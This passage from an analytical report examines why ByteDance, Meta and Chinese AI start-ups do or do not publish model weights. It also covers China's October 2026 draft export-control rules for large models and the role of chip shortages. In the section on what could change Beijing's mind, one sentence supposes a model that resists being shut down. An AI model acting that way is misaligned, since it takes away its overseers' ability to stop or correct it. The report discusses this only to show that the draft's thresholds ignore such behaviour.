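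ByteDance doesn't need model downloads to find users. Hugging Face reports that Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2026) gives 227 million monthly users for that month. The digest puts ByteDance's 2026 AI budget at 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion), with chips among the main expenses. By comparison, DeepSeek's whole funding round was reportedly worth around 100 billion yuan. ByteDance can buy enough chips to serve a huge audience itself, whereas Moonshot ran short within days of launching Kimi K3.

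Volcano Engine could also lose many customers if ByteDance published Doubao's weights, because Alibaba and every other cloud company could then sell them the same model. Volcano Engine had 49.2% of China's market for models sold through public clouds in the first half of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (datayuan, 2025).

ByteDance has not explained its choice as fully as Liang Wenfeng explained DeepSeek's, but its managers clearly want to earn more from selling access to models. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, has raised the revenue target for this business midway through each of the past three years. Cheng reports in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices* that Tan expects better models to bring in more cloud customers.

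It is unlikely that ByteDance keeps Doubao closed because it thinks it has the best model. China Electronics News (2026) reported in June that Doubao 2.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Pro, a software engineering test, but by then Anthropic's top models were Mythos and Fable. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports that ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff on 6 August that the company would accept a weaker position in the model race for a while to build a stronger technical foundation. Trailing the frontier made no difference to ByteDance's policy, but it pushed Alibaba towards openness, and Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max a week after Liang's statement.

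ByteDance may have lost some standing among programmers by keeping its models closed. KrASIA reports that Doubao-Seed-Code, a coding model from November 2025, drew less attention than Zhipu's GLM-5 or Moonshot's Kimi K2. One source blamed a lack of feedback from real use, since even ByteDance's own business teams were reluctant to adopt the model. In 2026 ByteDance began requiring several of its departments to use Seed models, which gives it testers that a start-up would have to find elsewhere.

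### Meta

Meta launched its open Llama models in February 2023. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open release would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies from controlling it. He also had a commercial reason. As Nolan (2025) recalls in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its revenue. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud service of its own, so it gained from letting cloud companies host Llama.

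Zuckerberg always allowed for exceptions. In 2024 he said on a podcast that a large enough jump in capability might make a model unsafe to open-source. On 30 July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". On an earnings call that day, transcribed by Meta (2025), he said his thinking had not particularly changed, because Meta had never open-sourced everything. But he added that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and that releasing them might mainly help competitors. When Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3, several hosts were selling access to it the same day, which suggests that he underestimated the benefit to everyone else.

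Meta stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model with Muse Spark, launched on 8 April 2026 as the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's shares rose 6%, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), but investors had also been waiting to see whether an expensive new laboratory could produce anything. By July Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 for less than most competitors charged for models of similar quality. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta could subsidise those prices with advertising revenue. Even so, free weights would now compete with a product Meta sold, a conflict Zuckerberg had been able to rule out in 2024.

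Competition from China then brought Meta partly back to openness. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer's licence as permissive. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg presented open American models as the way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). Meta also gave its independent board the job of approving the safety criteria for releases, according to *Zuckerberg's Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* (PYMNTS). DeepSeek's policy leaves such decisions to a committee of employees.

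By the time Meta kept its promise on 15 October, it had already launched newer models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without having decided whether to publish the model's weights. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The closed Muse Wonder models followed on 12 October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked them behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

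Meta did publish Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Lambert thinks is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. He places it near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Meta therefore released the weights of a model that Chinese open weights had already matched, and kept its newer models closed. Those looked stronger than anything Chinese developers had released by then. Meta had already been selling Muse Spark 1.2 for at least nine weeks, so this was a delayed release, step 3 of the scale.

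The licence is restrictive as well. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally uncertain whether anyone can train other models on those outputs. Zuckerberg's concern about size did not apply to this model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises as running on two Apple desktop computers.

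Wealth cannot explain why Meta opened Llama but closed Muse Spark, because the company was rich both times. The releases since August are consistent with Meta publishing a model once free Chinese models have taken away most of its advantage. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max for much the same reason.

### Video generation

Chinese developers have reached the frontier in video generation and come close to it in language models. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 took first place in several categories of independent rankings in April 2026, while still in closed beta, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. In August Liang Rubo told staff that ByteDance's Seedance was at the frontier of video generation, though he accepted a weaker position in AI models overall. If Chinese developers stop publishing weights once they lead, that should already be visible in video models.

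| Model | Developer | Weights released? |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance (up to 2.5, July 2026) | ByteDance | No |
| Kling (2024 and 2025 versions) | Kuaishou, a short-video platform | No |
| Wan 2.1 and 2.2 (February and July 2025) | Alibaba | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.5 (September 2025) | Alibaba | No, service only at launch |
| Hailuo 02 (June 2025) | MiniMax | No |
| H3 (July 2026) | MiniMax | Yes |

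Most of the strongest models in the table are closed, but only Wan became closed as it improved. Alibaba released the weights for two versions, then offered the next version, which could also generate sound, only as a service. ByteDance and Kuaishou kept their video models closed even before those models were among the strongest.

MiniMax switched from closed to open models. Liu (2026) notes in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that closed models had long dominated video generation when H3 came out. MiniMax promoted H3 largely on price, which was less than a third of that of mainstream models per second of high-resolution video, and said that users would be able to customise their own versions. A company trying to win customers from established closed models has good reason to offer both low prices and customisation.

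The short-video companies ByteDance and Kuaishou have reasons to keep their video models closed that have little to do with rankings, and they would probably have done so even if the models had been mediocre. ByteDance built Seedance 2.0 into its video editor, CapCut, which reportedly has 736 million monthly users on mobile, so it can reach more people with a new model than any download page could. It also suspended the model's rollout over copyright concerns after users made videos with recognisable characters and other protected material, according to Caixin Global's digest. It could not have done that if other people had already downloaded the weights.

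### What carries over to language models

ByteDance's decision to keep its best models closed is weak evidence about what DeepSeek or Moonshot will do, because ByteDance never depended on openness for its reputation. Its chatbot had a mass audience without it. Meta's decision is stronger evidence. Nolan credits Llama with giving Meta influence among AI developers while its rivals earned more from selling access, and Meta still closed its flagship.

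A company's size and profits also don't determine whether it releases its model weights. Xiaomi, which sells mass-market phones, published the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Baidu, which has its search engine, opened Ernie 4.5 while investing in its own AI chips and software tools, according to Hugging Face. Both companies could have afforded to keep these models closed. They had more to gain from outside developers than ByteDance did, because neither had a chatbot as popular as Doubao or as large a share of the market for model access.

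Alibaba is the developer most like ByteDance. It has a cloud business and other income, and it keeps nearly all its Max models closed. The start-ups, by contrast, have relied on open weights to win over foreign customers who had never heard of them or did not trust a Chinese API. ByteDance has less of this problem because it sells Doubao mainly in China.

However, strong free models from competitors limit what the start-ups can charge for a closed model, as they do for Meta. Meta's return to open weights adds to this pressure. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. If Moonshot or Zhipu closed its models, a foreign company that distrusts Chinese APIs could now switch to Muse Spark Open, although that model is weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

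The European Union's AI Act gives developers less reason to keep releasing model weights as they approach the frontier. Constantin points out that the Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. This applies to Meta and Chinese developers alike, though it probably matters much less than the need to find customers.

A start-up could also start keeping its best models closed, as ByteDance does, if its chatbot attracted a large audience. Moonshot earns most of its revenue from its API, and many of the developers who pay for it heard of Kimi because the weights were free. If Moonshot closed its models, it would risk losing that source of customers, however much money it had raised. The risk would be much smaller if most of its income came from chatbot users, who rarely know or care whether they could download the model.

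## The Chinese state: export controls on model weights

The Chinese government can stop developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing model weights, even if they want to. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed China's first export rule written for large AI models. The rule would cover nearly every Chinese model close to the frontier, but developers could still publish weights after little more than a filing. How long that exception lasts depends on the benefits and risks Beijing sees in open models.

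### From a court roundtable to a draft rule

Several Chinese legal scholars have argued in recent years that the state should regulate open models in tiers. In May 2026 the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that an official journal of the court published a summary of the discussion, which included the option of releasing the most sensitive models only within China.

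Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the criterion on computer flaws would already cover most flagship models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability before release.

Manus, a start-up that built an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. In August Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sees the case as an important push towards the October rules. In June Trivium China (2026) described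 research by Chinese scholars who called the state's management of its existing technology export list "weak" and thought this was no longer acceptable now that China led the world in some technologies.

MOFCOM held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that the participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the national security law, and of restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two of the sources said the scope was still undecided and any limits might apply only to future models. The consultations were continuing on 21 July,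 when the *Financial Times* reported on them, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

Between those two reports, on 17 July, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that many people outside China took as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks they overlooked half the speech. Openness was part of the first of Xi's four views on AI, but the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and the speech closed with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source had also appeared in a government AI plan in 2017, before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that the leadership wants both openness and control and had not yet worked out how to balance them.

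### What the draft covers

On 16 October the two ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The catalogue has existed in some form since 2001. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and exporting a restricted one requires a government licence. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* shows that the official grounds for prohibiting a technology are almost identical to those for restricting it, and include national security, the public interest and public morality. The ministries therefore have wide discretion over how to classify a technology.

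The draft adds 40 technologies from AI, biomedicine and solar power, 23 of them in AI. Some of the AI entries concern chip design and the fast connections inside large computing clusters. The strictest entries on models would ban companies from exporting any model, whatever its size, that was trained on "core data", China's most closely guarded class of data. They would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Exports of models trained on "important data", the next class down, would be restricted.

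A general-purpose model such as Kimi or Qwen would more likely fall under the entry for the core technology of large models. As 荣 reports, this is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- **Training compute:** training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- **Size:** the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- **Rank:** its capability is among the top ten in the world.

Qwen3.8-Max, the model Alibaba opened in August, illustrates how differently these tests work. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it passes the size threshold. The amount of computing needed to train it depends on a smaller number, because the model uses only about 95 billion of its parameters to process each token. A common rule of thumb is:

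training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight needed to train on one token. Two of these process the token, as the computer multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more. Training Qwen3.8-Max on one token therefore takes about 6 × 95 billion, or 570 billion, operations. Dividing 10²⁶ by 570 billion gives about 175 trillion tokens.

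Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. With the same amount, Qwen3.8-Max would have needed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The real figure may be higher because developers now use a lot of computing for post-training, but it would have to be almost five times as high to reach the threshold. If the model used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token, 7 trillion tokens would be enough. The compute test therefore hardly affects the way Chinese developers currently build models. It would also be hard for outsiders to check, whereas anyone can count the parameters in a published file.

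The ranking test matters most for developers approaching the frontier, because a company that could avoid the size threshold with a smaller model would have to build a worse one to avoid the ranking test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size threshold, but 荣 puts it in the global top ten, so it would meet the ranking test. The new rules would not restrict it in practice, because DeepSeek has already published its weights. Neither 荣 nor the state media account of the rules names the ranking to be used, and the choice could affect which models are covered because a model's score can vary with who runs the test.

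The draft also has entries for hacking tools, which may matter more to open models than the three thresholds. It would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. Both entries seem to be written for specialised systems, but a strong general model can do both jobs, and officials who wanted to block its release could argue that it contains a prohibited technology. This gives developers another reason to remove hacking skills from their models before publishing them, as Moonshot did.

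### How a restricted model can still go abroad

The draft is less severe than the word "restricted" suggests, because its rules depend on how a model reaches foreign users. MOFCOM explained this in a Q&A that 凤凰网 published in full on the day of the announcement.

| Route to foreign users | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
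| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

MOFCOM said a company could "basically" export under an automatic licence as soon as it had filed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reported that models developers had already opened were exempt and that future ones could have automatic licences. These concessions are for restricted technologies, and a model trained on core data could not be exported by making it open source unless it was already public.

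Suppose Alibaba had the successor to Qwen3.8-Max ready and the draft were in force. It could sell access to customers in Germany without a licence, and it could publish the weights after obtaining an automatic one. To install the unpublished model in a German carmaker's data centre, it would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. But once Alibaba had published the weights, the carmaker could download and install them without asking anyone, so the state's only chance to control an open model is just before its release.

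The draft also treats closed models more leniently than open ones in one respect. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max, which is above the size threshold, only as a service, so it has nothing to file. If it released the weights, it would have to file with MOFCOM. Filing is probably too easy to influence that choice today. If MOFCOM made it harder, developers could avoid it by keeping their weights private and still earn money abroad.

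### Registration in the meantime

The thresholds are still proposals, but since the day the announcement was published, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case that MOFCOM specifies. The registration must include the names of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal, according to the ministry's text of the announcement (商务部, 2026). Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

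These questions fit a sale like that of Manus much better than a release of weights. A developer that posts a model on Hugging Face charges nothing and doesn't know who will download it or in which country. But an open licence gives foreigners permission to use the model, and at least two developers have registered.

On 22 October, *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a post from a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad. Some English-language reports made this sound like permission. For example, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translated the sentence as saying that the companies had "obtained" rights to do so, and added that neither had immediately replied to questions. The announcement requires companies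 to register but has no approval step, so the episode shows that companies can complete the registration process, but not that officials examined the models and found them safe.

The post did not name the models. The most likely are DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was updated on 17 October, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, whose weights were released on 23 October. Both are far below 2 trillion parameters. If these were the models, the companies may have counted them among the world's top ten or registered as a precaution. Precaution would be sensible, since exporters have to judge for themselves whether the rules apply and the rules were a week old.

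Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because, with 2.8 trillion parameters, it is clearly above the size threshold. Moonshot launched it a week after the announcement and published the weights almost as quickly as it had those of Kimi K3 in July, before there was any registration. Whatever Moonshot had to file caused no noticeable delay.

It is unclear whether the ministries have finalised the catalogue since public comments closed on 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. For the previous revision, MOFCOM asked for comments on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and put the final version into force about six months later, in July. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final in the spring of 2027, and companies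 would keep registering until then.

### Protection for open release

In July officials were discussing limits on open models, and scholars had proposed security reviews for the strongest ones, but the October draft imposes neither on an ordinary open release. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions, told the state media outlet 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had adjusted some of the AI entries over several months and had taken up many of the companies' concerns. The outlet has good reason to present the process as friendly to business, but the draft does contain the exemptions, and companies got most of what they could have asked for.

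The draft may even reduce the risk to developers of releasing weights. Before October, a company that wanted to publish a very strong model had to guess whether officials would object. Now it has numbers to check, a procedure to follow and a public statement from MOFCOM that the state encourages open source. Companies that want to move their technology abroad through a sale or a change of owner face much more scrutiny. On this reading, the ministries were trying to prevent another case like Manus, and they wrote the exceptions so that the rules would not restrict open models.

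Beijing also has good reasons to want open weights. China has much less computing power than the United States. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of the American total, which put it two years behind. If Chinese companies publish their models, foreign users can run them on foreign chips, and developers around the world help improve them. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to open models, which makes customers less dependent on Nvidia.

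Releasing model weights also benefits China diplomatically. At the July conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries with AI. Free models are the most useful thing China can offer those countries. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that build on Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too, and describes this as "using technology to carry rules".

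Open weights also help China's own security, because a ministry, bank or army unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. The state could keep this benefit even if developers stopped publishing, by having them give the weights only to selected Chinese institutions. The other benefits, including foreign chips, foreign developers and influence in poorer countries, depend on foreigners being able to download the models.

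### A way to stop it

The same draft would give officials a much better tool for closing a model. Developers would have to apply for a licence, so officials would know about a release in advance and could hold it back by not issuing one. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

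The ministries can withdraw every protection the draft gives to open release. MOFCOM has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It presents this as a way to remove outdated technologies, but it can use the same procedure to tighten the rules without a new law. If it dropped the automatic licence for models above the three thresholds, they would go through ordinary licensing, much like the system Chen Bing proposed in May. Even before the catalogue is final, MOFCOM can order companies to register kinds of export that the announcement does not mention.

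The state media account 玉渊谭天 describes the catalogue as a step towards a wider goal of "targeted interception", the ability to identify and block particular transfers that endanger national security. The account presents disguised business deals as the main problem, whereas an open release on Hugging Face is public. But officials who can find and block one transfer in a complicated commercial network could easily block a release that the developer has announced on its website.

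Beijing already had this power, since a phone call to the company would probably have been enough. The draft makes it easier to use. A secret order to Moonshot would look arbitrary and might frighten investors in every other AI company, whereas a licensing decision under published criteria would look like ordinary trade policy and could apply to one model without affecting the others.

Both readings are probably right. So far, all the evidence on how officials use the rules favours developers: two smooth registrations and the prompt release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the world. MOFCOM is not known to have refused or delayed any open release. But this record spans less than two months and covers models that Beijing had little reason to stop. Chinese developers can expect to keep publishing for as long as the government wants them to, and the draft has made it easier for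 the government to reverse its position.

### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster thinks fear of dissidents using open models is an unlikely reason for the Communist Party to turn against them, though people outside China often expect it to be. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, whether or not a model wrote the message. Chinese developers also train political limits into the weights. Users can try to remove these limits, but running one of the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is difficult to assemble unnoticed. Discontent too widespread for the police to contain would threaten the Party with or without AI.

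Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger for export controls. Reuters' sources said in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at exploiting software flaws, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Closing Chinese models would not reduce that danger and might increase it, since Chinese security teams can use open models to look for flaws in their own systems. Export controls could, however, reduce the risk of criminals or a hostile group attacking Chinese targets with a Chinese model. MOFCOM raised a similar concern when it warned that "non-state actors" could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure.

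One explanation Webster considered in August for why this risk had not yet led to a crackdown was that Chinese models were not good enough at hacking. American and British government testers had rated their offensive abilities as lagging significantly. That explanation weakened within two weeks, when Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had done almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of exploiting software flaws. The government let the release go ahead, so Beijing evidently tolerates more hacking ability than one might have guessed, at least until someone uses a published model to do serious damage in China. After such an attack, officials could readily use the entries on malicious code and software flaws to stop the next release.

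The leadership also worries about loss of control, though the draft does little to address it so far. Xi raised it in July, and MOFCOM gave keeping AI under human control as one purpose of the new rules. In September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But the thresholds for general models are based on computing, size and rank, so a model that resisted being shut down would be treated the same as one that didn't. To hold back models for this reason, officials would need new criteria or would have to rely on developers' tests, such as those in DeepSeek's December policy. Webster adds, citing the China scholar Matt Sheehan, that "control" in Xi's speech means more than preventing an AI from going rogue. In this wider sense, every open model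 is out of control, because it spreads beyond the reach of the state.

The risk most closely tied to the frontier is that China might gain a technical lead and restrict exports to protect it. Beijing has used the catalogue this way before, adding battery manufacturing technologies in July 2025. CSET saw this as a sign of China's confidence that it led the world in them. Officials had little reason to restrict technologies in which foreigners were ahead. Chinese experts defended the October draft in similar terms. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), trade professor Cui Fan said the catalogue helps to prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies. An unnamed manager at a solar company described the strategy as opening up mature technologies while protecting the most advanced ones.

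Applied to AI, that strategy would mean publishing last year's model and keeping this year's at home, which would put China at step 3 or 4 of the scale, delayed or partial release. The reasoning that has made open release acceptable would also no longer apply. The Zhipu engineer who told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little was assuming that the United States already had better ones. If the best model were Chinese, publishing it would give American companies a better model than their own, and they could run it with more computing power than its developer could afford.

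Beijing does not appear to think that this moment has come. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all. Chinese companies also spend far less. According to Cheung and Wang, the leading Chinese technology groups together put less than $40 billion into AI in 2025, while the four biggest American groups put in $350 billion or more. A country in that position gains more from having the world use its models than from withholding them. But that position can change quickly, as it did in solar power and batteries, and under the ranking test MOFCOM would already have the leading Chinese model on its list.

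## How chip shortages affect the decision to release

China's shortage of computing power gives Beijing a reason to favour open weights, and may also be why developers release them. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. If these restrictions are the main cause of Chinese openness, developers will probably stop releasing weights once they can get enough chips.

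### Why a developer short of chips might publish

A developer uses chips both to train a model and to answer its users, so it needs more chips as the model becomes popular. If it can't get them, it has to turn customers away, make them wait or raise its prices. Publishing the weights lets third-party hosts serve those customers on chips the developer could not have bought.

A developer may lose fewer sales by publishing its model's weights when it is short of chips. Suppose a developer can process 5 trillion tokens a day, but customers want 20 trillion. If it keeps the model closed, customers take the other 15 trillion to competitors. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model and handle the 15 trillion while the developer's own chips stay busy. But if the developer had enough chips for all 20 trillion, it could have served every customer who moved to another host, so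 it may lose a large part of its sales by publishing.

Customers who use third-party hosts still help the developer somewhat, because they learn the model's name, report its faults and build on it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, outsiders had uploaded more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen to Hugging Face. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or had to adopt it.

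A chip shortage gives a developer reason to release weights only if the companies that would host the model have chips the developer lacks. Foreign hosts usually do, since they can buy from Nvidia. Hosts in China face the same shortage as the developer, so when they offer the model, users mostly move from one Chinese company to another. The reason to release is therefore strongest for companies that want foreign customers, such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

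Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 fits well with the idea that chip shortages encourage developers to release weights, because other companies hosting the model took on customers that Moonshot had too few chips to serve. But Moonshot began publishing weights when it had too few users. The shortage therefore made openness more useful to the company but was not its original reason for releasing weights.

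Chip shortages explain DeepSeek's openness less well. In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting with investors circulated that the company had not confirmed. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks as "widely attributed" to Liang Wenfeng. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Yicai Global) reports that Liang called computing power the main gap with the United States. But he reportedly also said that demand, not computing power, would limit sales to businesses. The reasons he reportedly gave for openness were the company's sense of purpose and his belief that no one company could keep so large a market to itself.

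An outside estimate suggests that DeepSeek could serve its paying customers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates demand for its API and business products at roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chatbot. The 16,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly received could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran its smaller V4-Flash model. DeepSeek is mainly short of chips for training larger models, and outside hosts cannot relieve that shortage by serving a model that is already trained.

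Openness might still save training chips indirectly. If one developer publishes a method that works, others can skip the experiments that led to it. But a developer gets this benefit from what its competitors publish, whether or not it publishes anything itself.

### The benefit to Chinese chipmakers

A second argument links the shortage to Chinese-made chips. Every AI chip needs software that turns a model's calculations into instructions for that chip. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is well established, while Chinese alternatives are "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

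Open weights help chipmakers improve the software for their chips. An engineer at Huawei can download a leading model, run it on the company's Ascend chips, find the slow steps and rewrite the software that runs them. The engineer can then check that the new software works correctly by comparing the model's answers with those from an Nvidia chip. With a closed model, Huawei would need the developer's help. Huawei said in September 2025 that its customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models, and that it had taken their feedback seriously.

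DeepSeek seems to want a stronger Chinese chip industry. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang bought Huawei chips mainly to support domestic hardware. He reportedly said larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that they had done some of the training. Cunningham finds it plausible that Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's customer traffic and much of its post-training. Neither DeepSeek's nor Huawei's statements show that Ascend chips did the initial training, which takes much more computation.

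On 6 July Meituan, a food-delivery and local services group, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, for free commercial use. Meituan trained the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Caixin Global's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). Huawei and two smaller chipmakers, Moore Threads and MetaX, immediately confirmed that their hardware could run it.

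Cunningham checked whether Meituan's account was feasible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token puts the total at about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. On 50,000 of those, the final run would take about 33 days. Meituan did not publish the actual duration or say how much time it lost to failures.

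A Chinese company trained LongCat, a very large model, without Nvidia chips. But outside benchmarks place it near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so LongCat isn't evidence that a company can reach the frontier this way. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

Open weights help chipmakers, which explains Beijing's interest in them better than it explains a company's decision to publish. The developer pays for the model, but the chipmaker gets better software, which helps everyone who buys its chips, including the developer's competitors. DeepSeek could instead give Huawei the weights under a private contract. Publishing them also reaches smaller chipmakers and their customers, but that matters more to a government building an industry, or to a founder who shares that aim, than to most shareholders.

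### How large the shortage is

The best-known figure for the shortage, the 5% of American computing power that Cheung and Wang attribute to Liang, is also one of the least precise. In the leaked remarks, he reportedly said, more loosely, that Chinese developers do the same work about two years later with a twentieth of the computing power. This is an executive's round number for the computing power needed to build comparable models, not a count of the chips in each country.

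In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could be between 36,000 and 141,000 chips, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the site's cooling units, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

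This compares only two data centres, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese ones may be slightly larger. By their sales figures, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has roughly three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Together they are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, well below the 1.1 million or so at Colossus 2 alone. This total leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies also own.

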